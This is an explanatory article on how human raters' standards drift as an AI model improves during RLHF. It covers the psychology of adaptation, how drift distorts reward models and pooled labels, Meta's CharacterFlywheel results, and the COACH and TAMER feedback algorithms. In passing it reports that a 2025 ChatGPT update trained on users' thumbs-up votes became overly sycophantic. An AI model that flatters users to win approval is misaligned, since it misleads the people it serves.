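# How human raters' standards shift as an AI model improves during training

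## How people's ratings train a model, and what can shift in them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result. They can score a chess program by its wins, but no formula captures a helpful answer or a fair summary, although most people can tell a good one from a bad one. People judge what the model produces, and training pushes the model toward the kind of output they favored. Both ChatGPT and Claude depended heavily on these judgments.

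Raters are the people, paid or volunteer, who judge a model's outputs. RLHF treats their judgments as measurements of those outputs, but judgments from different months are comparable only if the raters' standards stay the same. Someone who has read a year of steadily improving answers may find ordinary what once looked impressive. Drift is a change over time in the judgment that the same output receives. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports a case of drift on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters rejected the same pairs of unchanged models more and more often.

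*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the difficulty to the origins of RLHF. Reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics from control engineering, where the reward is a fixed function, so the same action in the same situation always earns the same number. RLHF replaces that function with human preferences, which change as people gain experience.

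### The training loop

The loop starts with a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on answers that people wrote. The developers collect prompts, have the model produce two or more outputs for each, and ask raters to judge them. They use many of these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score that is high when raters would probably approve of the output. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then gradually adjusts the main model so that its outputs earn higher scores. This stage uses the reward model because it requires far more judgments than people could supply. The improved model then produces new outputs, which go back to the raters.

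Developers usually collect judgments repeatedly rather than once. Lambert explains why in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each model has its own typical phrasing and mistakes, so judgments are most useful for training when they concern outputs from the current model or a closely related one. Practitioners call such data "on-policy". Collecting it means that raters see different material whenever the model changes.

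Data companies deliver judgments in weekly batches, and Lambert describes a typical contract as running for six weeks. Buyer and vendor spend most of the early weeks narrowing down what they want, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the data from that period. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Meta gathered the preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. A rater who stays through a campaign like that can easily be judging much better outputs at the end than at the beginning. Labs also use judgments from AI models, though the proportions of human and AI judgments used for the latest models are not public.

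### Absolute ratings and comparisons

Raters can judge outputs in two ways. In an absolute rating, they judge a single output, for example by giving it a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down. To do this, they need some idea of what a 4 looks like, or of what deserves a thumbs up. In a comparison, they see two outputs together and choose the better one, so they can judge each against the other.

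The number a rater enters doesn't show which kind of judgment it is. Comparisons often use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". A 4 on this scale means that B is somewhat better than A, but B could still be bad. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint. Developers usually reduce these grades to a choice of A or B before they fit the reward model.

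According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. But ratings can also be used for training. Some datasets begin as ratings, and developers later turn them into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring output for a prompt with a lower-scoring one. Other training methods use thumbs up and thumbs down directly. If both outputs are wrong, a comparison records only which one the rater picked as less wrong, while ratings would show that both are wrong.

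To turn comparisons into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that statisticians published in 1952. It gives every output a score s and makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If output A scores 2 and output B scores 1, A has about a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance, because only the difference matters. Fitting a reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena's apply the same rule to whole models instead of single outputs, and report the result on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

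### Quality and standard

Chen and colleagues offer a simple account of a vote that keeps the two kinds of judgment apart. A voter sees two answers and perceives a quality in each, q_a and q_b. The voter also holds a standard, r_t, the quality an answer must reach at time t before the voter accepts it. Two rules then settle the vote:

- The vote is "both are bad" when the better of the two answers falls below the standard, that is, when max(q_a, q_b) < r_t.
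- Otherwise the voter picks the better answer, so A wins when q_a > q_b.

Suppose q_a is 6 and q_b is 5. If the voter's standard, r_t, is 4, the voter picks A. If the standard rises to 7, the same voter rejects both answers. If the voter has to choose one, the choice is still A, because the second rule doesn't use r_t. A single rating works like the first rule. A thumbs up means that q has reached r_t, and a five-point scale amounts to four such standards, each higher than the last.

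The account is deliberately simple and leaves out ties, which real voters use often. It also doesn't guarantee that comparisons will look stable in the data when the standard rises. A higher standard moves some pairs from "one answer wins" to "both are bad". If those pairs were unusually lopsided or unusually close, the stronger model's share of the remaining wins will change even though nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and base their prediction of stable comparisons on psychology instead. They argue that drift in a remembered reference should mostly not affect a choice between two things in view, because that choice doesn't require the reference.

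### What else might have changed

A shift in the raters' standard can move average ratings up or down, but so can at least four other causes.

Ratings may shift because the model's outputs have changed. Training is meant to change them, but they can also change in a product that seems to stay the same. A company can update the model without renaming the product. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March. Even a model with fixed weights can answer differently if its operator changes the hidden instructions or the limit on answer length.

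The prompts may have changed, because people bring a model harder problems as they learn what it can do. An equally capable model then does worse on average, so q falls even if raters judge the same way as before.

Ratings may shift because different people are giving them. Research on online reviews has long explained the falling scores of unchanged products this way, since early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do. On a voting site, enthusiasts might likewise arrive before skeptics. If only the pool of raters changed, each rater would be as lenient as before, so following the same people over time can test this explanation.

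The raters may be looking more closely. Someone who has learned where models go wrong checks the citations and runs the code, and so notices flaws that a casual reader misses. In the account above, closer reading lowers q and a rising standard raises r_t, and either change alone can turn an acceptance into a rejection. Chen and colleagues call both "pickier" and concede that votes cannot separate them. They suggest using answers with known flaws, which could separate them because raters who catch more of the flaws are reading more carefully, whether or not their standard has changed.

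In commercial data collection, average ratings can also shift because the written instructions change, since the buyer and vendor revise the task during the first weeks. On a public site, changes to the page design can have the same effect. A flat average doesn't prove that nothing changed, because raters' standards may have risen at the same pace as the outputs improved.

### Why a standard would move at all

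Psychologists had studied the last possibility, a moving standard, for decades before anyone trained a language model. Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory from the 1930s to the 1970s, starting from a problem in color vision (Edwards, 2018, *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*). In this theory, a person's past and present experiences of the relevant kind combine into a weighted average, the adaptation level (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023, *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*). Something at that level seems average to the person, who judges everything else by its distance from it. The adaptation level includes experience from earlier life, which Helson called the residual context. In a 1963 study, children of about ten put middle age at 36 on average, college students at 41, and people in their seventies at 49.

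Applied to AI, the theory implies that a rater's standard slowly moves toward the general quality of the outputs they have seen, wherever they saw them. This is adaptation. Contrast is a different, short-lived effect, in which a mediocre output looks worse because it comes right after a very good one.

Allen Parducci objected that a single average throws away too much. His range-frequency theory keeps the whole distribution of what a person has seen, and Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, states it in one line:

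J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. R, the range value, is the item's position between the worst and best items in the context, so an item halfway between them has an R of 0.5. F, the frequency value, is the share of items in the context that rank below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much R and F each count toward J.

In a 1968 experiment, Parducci had people turn over cards to win small sums and rate their satisfaction with each from 1 to 7. Everyone's winnings averaged 14 cents. The first group won sums from 1 to 21 cents, with the larger ones common, while the second won sums from 7 to 27 cents, with the smaller ones common. The first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second's 3.4, close to the 4.5 and 3.5 that the theory predicts with w at one half. None of the 30 people in the second group averaged as high as 4.5, although their worst and best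 prizes were both larger than the first group's.

Parducci then calculates what happens if the experimenter replaces half of the first group's top prizes with larger ones of 30 cents. The predicted average rating drops from 4.5 to 4.0, because the new maximum makes every other prize look smaller. Raters might react similarly when a much better model occasionally appears among the usual ones, but this is only an analogy. Parducci's evidence comes from coins, weights, squares and sweetened drinks, where the experimenter controls nearly everything that counts as context, whereas nobody controls what chatbot raters read before a session.

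Raters' standards can also rise when the best output is no better than before. For example, a batch might have seven outputs, of quality 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10. If training removes the three worst kinds, the next batch has only 5, 6, 7 and 10. The output of quality 7 would then get a lower rating, assuming that raters use a five-point scale, give range and rank equal weight, and have only the current batch in mind.

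| For the output of quality 7 | Early batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Range value R | 5/8 = 0.63 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Frequency value F | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Judgment J | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Score, 1 + 4J | 3.9, so a 4 | 3.1, so a 3 |
| Average quality of the batch | 5.3 | 7.0 |

The output's rating drops by one category, although the output hasn't changed and the best output in the batch is no better than before. A score of 4 used to require a quality somewhere between 6 and 7, and now requires more than 7. Adaptation-level theory also predicts a lower rating, because the output's quality of 7 was well above the old average of 5.3 but only equals the new one. The drop would be smaller if the rater remembered the earlier batch. A rater who gave the old and new averages equal weight would have an adaptation level of about 6.1, and would still find the output a little better than average.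 Comparisons between outputs don't change, since 7 beats 6 and loses to 10 in either batch.

The two theories do differ in other cases. Birnbaum and Rouvere asked people how satisfied they would be with various salaries, given what others earned for the same work, and used the answers to test six theories of context. By changing the shape of the pay distribution, and separately its lowest and highest values, they produced patterns that adaptation-level theory could not fit. Range-frequency theory was the only one of the six consistent with all the results. People's own incomes also seemed to be part of the context, which supports Helson's idea of residual context even though his single average could not explain the results. A developer therefore can't predict raters' scores from the average quality of the outputs they have seen alone, since the worst and best outputs have separate effects.

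### Two meanings of "anchor"

The word "anchor" has two nearly opposite uses in this field. In psychology, it names a source of bias, a reference value already in the rater's mind that influences a judgment. Helson used it for a stimulus that gets extra weight in the adaptation level. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the term "anchoring and adjustment" famous for estimates that stay too close to a number the person has just considered. Birnbaum and Rouvere regard this as a simplified version of Helson's theory that leaves out the residual context.

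People who build rating systems use "anchor" for a remedy. An anchor item is an unchanged output, or pair of outputs, that raters judge again in each period. Chen and colleagues use "re-anchor" more loosely when they propose correcting absolute verdicts against frozen models, meaning fixed versions such as a dated release or a single published set of weights. A frozen model still receives new prompts, and its operator can still change its settings, so a saved prompt with its saved answers is a stricter anchor. The remedy works because seeing better outputs can raise raters' standards. If that has happened, the anchor item gets a lower score than it did last time, and neither the output nor the prompt can be the cause. A different set of raters or closer reading could also lower the score.

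## How a moving standard gets into the reward model

Suppose raters score each output by how far it exceeds their standard. An output of quality q then gets the label

y = q − r_t

Suppose also that the standard rises as the model improves, but only part of the way. Write Q_t for the average quality of batch t, and k for the share of the model's progress that the standard follows:

r_t = r_1 + k(Q_t − Q_1)

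The average label in batch t is Q_t − r_t. Its change since the first batch is therefore

(Q_t − r_t) − (Q_1 − r_1) = (1 − k)(Q_t − Q_1)

The change in ratings equals the real improvement multiplied by 1 − k. If k is 0, ratings rise by the full improvement, and if k is 1, they don't change. If k is above 1, ratings fall even though the model is getting better.

In this example, the average quality of five versions of a model rises from 5 to 9, and k is 0.8. For simplicity, the raters' standard starts at 0, so the first batch's ratings equal its quality.

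| Version | Average quality | Standard | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

The model has improved by 4 points, but its ratings have risen by only 0.8. Someone who has only the ratings can't distinguish this from a model that improved by 0.2 points per version under a fixed standard. Subtracting each batch's average from its ratings doesn't help, because that removes the real progress along with the drift. To recover k, a developer needs anchor items or a statistical model of how raters change.

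On Chatbot Arena, k may have been close to 1. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from the August 2024 votes would score about 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 votes, counting ties as half a win. Yet voters called both answers bad in 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. These figures don't give an exact k, partly because voters may also have submitted harder prompts over time.

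### What pooled ratings teach

Ratings preserve quality differences within a batch, because raters apply the same standard to every output in it. In the third batch, outputs of quality 6.5 and 7.5 get ratings of 4.9 and 5.9, still one point apart. Differences between batches shrink or reverse. An unusually good output from version 1, with a quality of 6, gets a rating of 6.0, while an average output from version 5, with a quality of 9, gets only 5.8.

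A reward model's input doesn't normally include the date of an output. The model can still underrate later versions, because their outputs have features that earlier ones lack. Suppose each version is one point better than the last because of one new behavior, such as checking arithmetic, that appears in all its outputs and in those of later versions. If raters' standards also rise, so that average ratings go up by only 0.2 when the behavior appears, a reward model fitted to the pooled ratings will give the behavior 0.2 points instead of 1. A behavior that varies within every batch, such as answering the whole question, will still get its full value.

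Training can then favor worse outputs. For example, an output that drops the arithmetic check but answers more of the question might lose 1 point of real quality and gain 0.3, a net loss of 0.7, while its reward model score rises by 0.1.

A moving standard distorts the reward model less when an improvement spreads gradually. Suppose a useful habit appears in 10% of outputs in the first batch, then in 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in the next four, and nothing else changes. With k at 0.8, an ordinary least-squares fit to the pooled ratings recovers about 74% of the habit's true value, because each batch contains outputs with and without the habit and the moving standard leaves the difference between their ratings intact.

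Differences between raters cause a similar problem. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some raters use only a narrow part of a 0–100 scale, some spread their scores out, and some start from a higher baseline. Pooling the raw scores confuses these habits with quality and produces a reward model that matches no individual rater. A rater whose standard has moved is like two raters with different baselines, except that two raters working at the same time can be given a random mix of outputs, which spreads the good ones across both. A rater who becomes harsher over time applies the harsher standard mostly to newer outputs, so the error falls mainly on those.

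A small labeling project gives an example of a jump between batches. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. In one group of recent papers, one rater labeled 5.6% of the examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the rater labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, a shift like this affects all groups of papers alike, so it distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts the absolute rates. The rater also judged 80 items twice without being told. Two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is consistent with a harsher standard, but two changes are too few to establish one.

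### Thumbs up and accept/reject

A moving standard also distorts yes-or-no labels. Suppose the standard for acceptance starts at 5 and again rises by 80% of the model's improvement. An output of quality 6.5 passes in the first two batches, when the standard is 5.0 and then 5.8, but fails in the last three, when it is 6.6, 7.4 and 8.2. A reward model trained on all five verdicts learns that such an output has a 40% chance of approval, when the actual chance was 100% in the first two batches and 0% in the last three.

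If quality within each batch follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, acceptance looks like this:

| Version | Accepted under the rising standard | Accepted under a fixed standard of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 98% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 79% | nearly 100% |

Yes-or-no labels also preserve less of the difference between outputs in a batch than scores do. In the fifth batch, outputs of quality 8.5 and 9.5 both pass, so the labels don't show which is better.

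Companies do train on such data. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal, and the updated model turned out to be too sycophantic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples.

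The reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests of ten versions. This is good evidence that the reward model can predict which of two current candidates users will like more. The correlation doesn't show whether users' standards drifted, because each live test compared two versions at the same time with randomly assigned users, so users judged both by the same standard. Hearts could have become harder to earn between tests without lowering the correlation.

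Short training cycles limit the problem because standards have little time to shift within each cycle. Cursor, a coding tool, trains its suggestion model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and releases new versions frequently throughout the day. For its coding agent, Cursor can produce a new version about every five hours from users' interactions with the current one. Drift would matter more if the company compared acceptance rates from different months or pooled months of labels into one training set.

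### How comparisons can absorb a shift

When a rater compares two outputs side by side, the same standard applies to both, so a shift in that standard doesn't affect which one wins. But when developers build the comparison afterward from ratings in different batches, the two outputs may have been rated under different standards, and the worse one can win. In the example above, developers would record that the version 1 output, rated 6.0, beat the version 5 output, rated 5.8, although the version 1 output was 3 points worse.

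Experience can change what raters value as well as how much they demand. After months of fluent answers, raters might give less credit for fluency and more for accuracy. Their choices between a fluent answer and an accurate one would then shift toward the accurate one, and the shift wouldn't cancel out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how a reward model would absorb a shift like this. Their main concern is that raters who work for long periods under distressing conditions might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, but the algebra applies to any systematic shift.

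Say that raters in their usual state prefer A to B with probability p_0. A fraction f of the judgments comes from raters in the altered state, which raises that probability by δ. The reward model then trains on the mixture:

p = p_0 + fδ

If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.53. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so it moves from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. This change is small for one pair, but if it recurs across a class of prompts, the reward model can learn to score responses higher for whatever A has and B lacks.

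Training the main model can then magnify the bonus. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength λ, for moving far from the starting model. If training balanced reward and penalty optimally, a shift of 0.12 would multiply the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(0.12/λ). The odds would rise by 13% with λ at 1 and more than triple with λ at 0.1.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to estimate. In one of the framework's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. The average shift stays at 0.03, but the raters together provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

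The usual test of a reward model can miss the problem too. Developers hold back some judgments from training and check whether the reward model predicts them. If the same raters made these judgments with the same shifted standards, a reward model that has learned the shift will predict them better than one that hasn't.

This argument rests on a theoretical model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure the effect, and they describe their values for f, δ and the correlation as illustrative. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from people who compare chatbot answers. The argument extends to raters who have grown used to better outputs only if experience changes their preferences as well as their standard.

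### Why developers can't stop at one batch

A developer could avoid mixing standards by collecting only one batch of labels. But as the main model changed, the reward model would have to score outputs unlike any in its training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists unfamiliar outputs and drift in raters' labels as separate sources of error. It recommends repeated data collection to deal with unfamiliar outputs, but this also gives raters' standards time to shift.

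*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the value of repeated collection with small open models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. After one round, the simulated rater scored outputs below zero when training had moved the main model far from its starting point. After four rounds of new judgments and retraining, scores stayed positive even at that distance, though most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

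Training the reward model on the data from all rounds together gave the best results. Training on only the latest round did worse, as did training on a sample of that size drawn from every round. But the simulated rater was a frozen model, so its old judgments were as valid as its new ones. It also compared responses instead of rating them individually. The experiment supports pooling when the standard is fixed, but doesn't show how well pooling works with ratings from people whose standards rise.

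A reward model also has to suit the particular model it trains. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same starting model. Some reward models with high benchmark scores helped little, because they came from a different base model or had learned from different prompts. These mismatches did not develop over time, so they are only indirect evidence that reward models go stale. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model once after every two updates of the main model.

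### Fifteen versions at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated data collection on a large scale. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team at Meta built 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters chose the more engaging of two responses, and the team used these choices to train the main reward model. In a live test, the team compared training the same model on prompts from the latest version's conversations with training it on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts produced 10.6% more engagement depth, the team's measure of how much active users engage.

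The team also tested successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each had trained on every batch up to its own date. The table gives the percentage of raters' choices that each model predicted correctly when raters read finished conversations and judged the last response. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model trained through | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
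|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The reward models were right roughly 55–60% of the time on batches that came after their training, and 50–55% of the time, close to guessing, when raters chatted with the character themselves. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch without much loss on older ones. Nie and colleagues credit this compatibility between batches to their written guidelines, which they deliberately kept nearly unchanged as the product changed.

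That explanation is reasonable, but the team had no batches collected under changing guidelines for comparison. Compatibility also doesn't prove that the raters' standards stayed the same. A large reward model can recognize the style of different model versions and learn somewhat different preferences for each. And if raters became more demanding of every response, their comparisons wouldn't show it.

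Low accuracy on the next batch has at least three possible causes. The new responses may have features that were absent from the reward model's training data, the paired responses may be closer in quality, or the raters' preferences may have changed.

Reward models are less accurate on closer pairs because raters judge those pairs less consistently. A score gap of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance of being chosen, but a gap of 0.3 gives it only 57%, and even a perfect reward model could not predict raters' choices more accurately than that. Nie and colleagues saw the effect of inconsistent labels in a separate experiment with three raters per pair. Training on one randomly picked rater's choice per pair raised accuracy at predicting such choices only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three raters agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%.

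The later rows of the batch table suggest that closer pairs are unlikely to be the main cause of the low accuracy on finished conversations. Accuracy on the October batch rose from 57.2% to 72.1% once that batch joined the training data. If the test pairs were separate from the training pairs, raters' choices in that batch must have been fairly predictable from the start. The remaining explanations are that the responses were new to the reward model or that the raters had changed. Fresh labels would raise accuracy in either case, so the December raters would have to judge the September pairs again to separate the two.

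## The case for treating a rising standard as useful teaching

Good teachers raise their standards on purpose. A swimming coach praises a beginner for reaching the far end of the pool, and a few months later criticizes the same swimmer for an equally slow length. Both times, the coach is showing the swimmer how to improve on what they usually do, rather than measuring the two lengths on one scale. If raters treat an AI model in the same way, a reward model trained on their labels as if they were measurements will go wrong, but the labels may still be good teaching.

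### An experiment with virtual dogs

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback like this. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible, without stepping on green squares. After every step, participants moved a slider from −50 to 50. Positive values stood for praise and treats, negative values for scolding and a mild electric shock, and zero for doing nothing.

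The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what each kind of dog did. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two walks. On the third walk, every dog took the alright route, so all three groups saw the same first step and differed only in what they had seen before.

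| Dog's first two walks | Mean feedback on the first step of the third walk | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad tended to praise the step, while people in the other two groups tended to punish it. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as a learner improves, but those people might just have been tired. Tiredness doesn't explain why one group tended to praise a step that the others tended to punish.

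The result only partly fits the idea that people base their feedback on improvement. A dog that repeats its alright route hasn't improved or gotten worse, so its feedback should be close to zero, and the dog that used to be good should get the harshest feedback. Instead, the dog that repeated its route got −18.3. Participants knew a shorter route existed, and perhaps they punished the dog for not finding it. If so, their standard was somewhere between what the dog usually did and what they wanted it to do.

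The experiment also covers only a few minutes, and participants' expectations came partly from what the researchers told them. It shows that a learner's history can switch people's feedback between positive and negative, but not how far a standard moves over months of work.

### Feedback as a measure of improvement

Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of improvement on current behavior, called the advantage. Its definition starts from the learner's policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Q^π(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. V^π(s) is the average of these values over all the actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one. The advantage is the difference:

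A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the advantage as the gain from an action compared with the average action taken in that situation. This has the same form as a rating of q − r_t, where the standard r_t is the learner's own current average. MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of human feedback, and a 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also treats such feedback as an advantage rather than a reward.

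Two familiar habits of teachers follow from the definition. The first is that they praise a good action less as the learner masters it. As the learner comes to choose that action nearly every time, V^π(s) approaches the action's value, and the advantage approaches zero. The action is as good as ever, but it no longer improves on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this useful because raters can gradually reduce their feedback without announcing that training is over.

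Teachers also praise some behaviors and later punish them. Suppose a learner already behaves well except in one situation, where it has three possible actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. At first it almost always chooses the worst one, so V is about 0. Later it almost always chooses the best one, so V is about 10.

| Value of the action | Label early in training | Label late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
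| 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 10 | +10 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 early in training and −5 late, so the feedback points the learner toward a better action at every stage. A rater who praised only the best action would give no guidance to a learner that had never tried it.

### How COACH uses a label

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea and named it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH has no critic component and uses a person's feedback instead. An update works like this:

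1. The learner picks an action according to its current probabilities.
2. The rater gives feedback f, which can be positive or negative.
3. The algorithm matches f to an action from a fraction of a second earlier, because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react.
4. It calculates which small change in the policy's parameters, θ, would make that action more likely. It divides the change by the action's current probability, so that common actions don't gain just from coming up more often.
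5. It moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to f, or in the opposite direction if f is negative.

With a learning rate of α, the update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

COACH also keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one label can affect the steps that led up to it.

The example with three actions shows why contradictory labels can both help the learner. Suppose the policy is a softmax, which turns a numerical preference for each action into a probability, and α is 0.1. The early learner chooses the worst action 90% of the time, the middle one 8% and the best one 2%. A label of +5 for the middle action raises its probability to about 18% and lowers the worst action's to about 80%. The late learner chooses the best action 90% of the time, the middle one 8% and the worst one 2%. A label of −5 for the middle action lowers its probability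 to about 3% and raises the best action's to about 95%.

Under a fixed standard of 0, the late learner would get +5 for the middle action again, and that label would cut the best action's probability from 90% to about 80%. The drop would be temporary, because the best action would keep getting +10. The two standards produce the same update on average. The expected update is α Σ f(a)∇π(s, a), summed over the actions. Subtracting an amount b from every label changes it by −αb Σ ∇π(s, a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

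Raters therefore don't need to know the learner's exact average for COACH to work. They can be too harsh, as many seem to have been with the dogs, provided they are equally harsh toward every action in a given situation. But each label is more likely to help on its own when the standard is close to the learner's current level, which matters when a person has to supply the labels one at a time.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, five behaviors, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to neural networks that learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft. This version, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room from fewer than a hundred labels. In both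 projects the researchers gave the feedback themselves, so ordinary users might do worse.

### How TAMER can unlearn good behavior

TAMER, an earlier method introduced by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in 2008, learns to predict how much feedback each action will receive and chooses the action with the highest prediction. This works if a given action keeps receiving about the same feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which it doesn't. They wanted a TurtleBot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large number. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it one reward for staying still, it drove forward.

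The reward was positive but smaller than TAMER's prediction. Suppose TAMER predicted 8 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A reward of 1 for staying pulls the prediction for staying down, and once it falls below 3, the robot drives off. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive reward makes staying more likely. TAMER learned three of the five behaviors, but it tended to forget earlier ones when it learned new ones.

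Once raters take a good habit for granted, a reward model trained on their pooled ratings can undervalue it, much as TAMER can. The two are similar partly because one line of work led to the other. Arumugam and colleagues describe an influential 2017 method, which trained a reward model on people's preferences between short clips of behavior, as inspired by TAMER. But because that method used comparisons, fading praise would have affected it less.

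### When COACH goes wrong

COACH can also settle on poor behavior, depending on the kind of feedback people give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyzes three kinds. With reward feedback, the rater scores only an action's immediate payoff. With policy feedback, the rater gives 1 if the action is the one they wanted and 0 if it isn't. With advantage feedback, the rater scores the action's improvement on current behavior.

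COACH goes wrong under reward feedback because it leaves out the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. In the paper's example, a learner can go left for 4 points now and 10 on the next step, or right for 10 points now and nothing afterward. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH learns as though γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is below 0.6 and it should go right.

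Shah and colleagues' variant of COACH, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γ^t. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a locally optimal policy. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, it did well with all three, while TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback. Knox and Stone had argued that TAMER should cope with changing feedback because it never stops updating.

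According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, COACH can do badly under all three kinds of feedback. In the paper's analysis, however, only reward and policy feedback cause problems, and COACH should converge under advantage feedback. The flaw therefore appears when raters keep a fixed standard, so it isn't an argument against a rising one. It also matters little when a rater judges a chatbot's answer as a whole, because there are no later steps to discount.

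A developer still has to know which kind of feedback people are giving. COACH suits raters who score improvement, and TAMER suits raters who score actions on a fixed scale, but the people who trained the dogs gave feedback that fell between the two.

### What happens when labels are stored

COACH can learn from contradictory labels because it uses each one while the rater still holds the standard behind it. Pooling the labels removes this benefit. In the example with three actions, the middle action's +5 and −5 average to zero.

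The labels for the other two actions also lose most of their information, because the learner produces the worst and best actions mostly when they earn 0. Suppose raters give 100 labels in each period, 90 to the learner's usual action and 5 to each of the others. The pooled averages for the three actions are then about −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The best action appears only about 1 point better than the worst, when it is really 10 points better.

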